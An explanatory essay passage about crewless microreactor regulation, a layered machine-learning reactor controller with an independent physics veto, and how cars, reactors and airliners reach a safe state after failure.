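Comments closed on 15 June 2026. A presidential order requires the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026.

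### Why the NRC and ten attorneys general disagree

The NRC bases its case on the physics of the small reactors it reviewed, which can often absorb and lose their heat for long periods without active equipment or operators. Many also run at low pressure. The agency argues that engineers can understand how such reactors behave without the elaborate risk assessments that large plants need. It also wants flexible rules because the designs use many different fuels and coolants.

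The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia object that these benefits are mostly unproven. Their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) calls many of the designs "largely untested and experimental". They also complain that each applicant could choose its own definitions, quality programme and design standards, which would leave outsiders with few fixed benchmarks. They want the NRC to set explicit safety parameters for each type of fuel and design, and to slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to set them.

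The NRC and the attorneys general judge the applicant's choice of accident analysis differently. An applicant may assume a severe release regardless of how likely it is, or do more work to show that only a smaller release is credible. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could therefore have different site boundaries, and considers both safe because each meets the dose limit. The attorneys general see this as a choice between stricter and looser standards of proof.

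Physics supports the NRC's position for a reactor that is small, slow to heat and built as designed. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Under the proposal, an applicant could demonstrate the six attributes through analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these. If the analysis is wrong at a staffed plant, someone may notice and compensate. A plant without a crew lacks that protection, so its designers need better evidence that the analysis is right.

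Mass production makes this more important. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cost estimate assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. Its summary page, *Proposed Part 57*, says one construction permit could cover many sites, including some within population centres. The agency doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at any of them. Building many copies lets engineers learn from each one, but it also repeats any mistake in the shared design, software or maintenance instructions.

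### A controller for a reactor with no crew

Even an inherently safe reactor needs something to start it, change its power and respond to minor faults. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose a controller for a microreactor small enough to move by helicopter. They work for MSBAI, which is developing the controller. The test case is a reactor that produces about 100 kilowatts of heat and might run with no crew on site and an unreliable communications link.

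Rotating drums around the core control its power. Each drum mostly reflects neutrons back into the core but has one section that absorbs them, so turning it raises or lowers the reactivity. The proposed system would decide how to turn the drums in three layers:

1. A model trained on simulations suggests and ranks possible movements.
2. A check compares the model's predictions with the plant's actual readings. If they differ by more than a set amount, the system downgrades the suggestion.
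3. A simplified but validated physics model tests the movement against fixed limits on reactivity, fuel temperature and the cooling system. It runs about 100 variations of the action, and can veto the movement however highly the learned model ranked it.

If no suggestion passes, or the reactor leaves the conditions for which engineers have validated the physics model, a conventional protection system takes over and moves the reactor towards a safe shutdown. The system also alerts a remote supervisor, who can intervene or shut the reactor down whenever the link is working. The supervisor is on the loop, and the design doesn't depend on a reply.

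The veto matters because a learned controller may trade safety for performance. In another of the company's projects, a simulation of drone teams, further training raised the share of successful missions from 56 to 70 per cent, but it also raised the share of runs with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Keeping the drones apart was one of several goals for their controller, and no independent check could reject a dangerous movement.

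Grosvenor and colleagues have demonstrated several parts of the reactor system in simulation. Their neutron calculations predicted the starting condition of a Chinese test reactor to within 0.06 per cent of the measured value. A prototype controller turned simulated drums to follow a power target, using a simple model with one temperature for the whole core. A learned model produced higher anomaly scores when the researchers added false temperature readings, cooling faults and power swings to simulated operating data.

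The layer that safety depends on is still a research goal. The researchers have not demonstrated the physics veto, the full coupled simulation of the reactor or the handover to the protection system, and they have not tested the controller on a working reactor. Accurate calculations of a reactor at rest are little evidence of how well it can be controlled during a fault.

Even an accurate physics model can approve a dangerous movement if its sensor data are wrong. If a temperature sensor reads 50 °C too low, the model may approve a movement that is safe at the reported temperature but dangerous at the real one. The second layer might catch the mismatch, unless the readings drift too slowly or fail together. The controller also has to predict events faster than they unfold, which is difficult with such a small core. The researchers point out that the core stores little heat, so its temperature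 changes quickly. It lacks the long delay that the graphite gave the larger reactor.

If the veto and the protection system work as intended, a poor learned model would cost the owner money through needless shutdowns but wouldn't endanger anyone. The safety argument then depends on the older, simpler parts of the design, and the learned model only has to make the reactor run more efficiently to be worth using.

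### Stopping safely

A machine can more easily do without people if it can reach a state that stays safe without further action. Cars, reactors and aircraft reach such a state in very different ways.

| | Driverless car | Reactor | Airliner in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way to a safe state | Brake or pull over | Stop the chain reaction, then lose heat | Descend and land |
| Time needed | Seconds | Seconds for the chain reaction, days or longer for the heat | Half an hour or more |
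| What must keep working | Brakes and steering | A route for the heat | Flight controls, sensors and usually the engines |

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can brake gently to a stop in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. After a failure, a car should reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and a fully driverless car has to do so without help. Stopping doesn't remove every danger. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian as it moved to reach such a state, and Waymo's stopped cars blocked traffic during the power cut. But stopping usually gives people time to deal with the dangers that remain.

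A reactor is an intermediate case. It can stop its chain reaction almost as fast as a car can brake, but its fuel continues to produce heat. After a day, the output is still about 0.5 per cent of full power, or 15 megawatts in the large reactor and 50 kilowatts in the 10-megawatt one. The smaller reactor might lose that heat through its walls, but the larger one still needs cooling after shutdown, as Duane Arnold did.

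An airliner cannot stop in flight as a car can on the road. If it loses all engine power at 35,000 feet, it can glide for roughly 180 kilometres, or about half an hour. A pilot or an automatic system has to control it throughout the glide, and it needs a suitable place to land. Far out over an ocean, even an aircraft with working engines may be hours from a runway.

This affects proposals to use fewer pilots. Manufacturers have suggested letting one pilot fly a long-haul airliner alone during cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that, with present cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, toilet breaks, the lack of a colleague to catch mistakes, and detecting that the lone pilot was incapacitated. A pilot who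 has just woken up also needs time to become fully alert. On Air France 447, the aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned from his rest.

The European finding concerns today's cockpits, so better automation could change it. Cruise is the quietest part of a flight, and a lone pilot would usually have little to do. But the second pilot is there for when something goes wrong, and the aircraft can't stop and wait for that pilot to wake up and understand the problem.

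An automatic landing system could let an airliner reach a safe state by itself. Garmin's Autoland has done this in one emergency, landing a small aircraft whose engines, controls and sensors were working. On Qantas flight 32, such a system would have had to determine whether the aircraft could still fly slowly enough to land with its damaged wing, and which readings about the wing were correct.
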